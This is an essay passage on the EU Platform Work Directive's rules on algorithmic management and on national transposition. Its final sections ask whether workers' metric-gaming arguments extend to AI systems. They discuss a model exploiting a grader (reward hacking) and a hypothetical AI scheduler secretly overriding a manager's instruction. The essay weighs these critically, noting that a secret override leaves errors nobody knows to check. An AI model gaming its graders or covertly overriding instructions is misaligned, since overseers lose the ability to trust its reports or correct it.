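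The directive also regulates algorithmic management. Workers gain the right to get information about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* explains. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, adds that platforms may not dismiss people by algorithm or track them off duty. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such a system or substantially changing it.

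Consulting workers may matter most when the metric itself is bad. If a driver wins a review of his suspension, the acceptance rule that led to it still applies to everyone else. Human review can also be unfair, as in Amazon's warehouses, where managers already reviewed the numbers and the result depended partly on whom they liked. A reviewer needs evidence besides the disputed score and the authority to overrule it.

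Many of these workers would gain nothing from the directive even if every country applied it. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that a platform is a service that organises people's paid work at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app, and uses automated monitoring or decisions. Ride-hailing clearly fits this definition, but a retailer's own warehouse probably doesn't, even if its software closely monitors the pickers.

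Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

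The European Commission can now send the late countries formal warnings and eventually take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays with a different directive. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, who fears that Czechia could use the new law to weaken protections in other sectors. It is too early to know whether workers who can contest a metric will game it less.

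### Whether the argument extends to AI systems

The argument about harm to others applies equally to AI systems. If a scheduling program enters false dates, patients wait just as long as they would if a clerk had entered them. The argument about information applies too, because a developer who catches a model exploiting a grader learns that the grader has a flaw.

Calling reward hacking self-defence also assumes that the model has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it in a way that matters morally. The picker's break is defensible because going without it is bad for her. Reward hacking isn't comparable evidence that an objective was harming a model, because training can reinforce an exploit that doesn't benefit the model. Even if a model has interests, one would still have to show that a particular exploit protected them.

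Agreed terms of work don't apply well to a model, because it never accepted a job. Its developer's written instructions can still serve as a standard for its behaviour, but they aren't an agreement between two parties.

Even if an AI system has no interests of its own, the interests of the people it affects raise a harder problem. Suppose a manager tells an AI scheduler to record every long wait as zero. Disobeying would serve patients better, and the scheduler could refuse openly or secretly enter the true dates. Both would keep the record accurate. But if the scheduler has misunderstood and the instruction was a proper correction, an open refusal lets someone fix the mistake, while a secret override leaves a wrong date that nobody knows to check.
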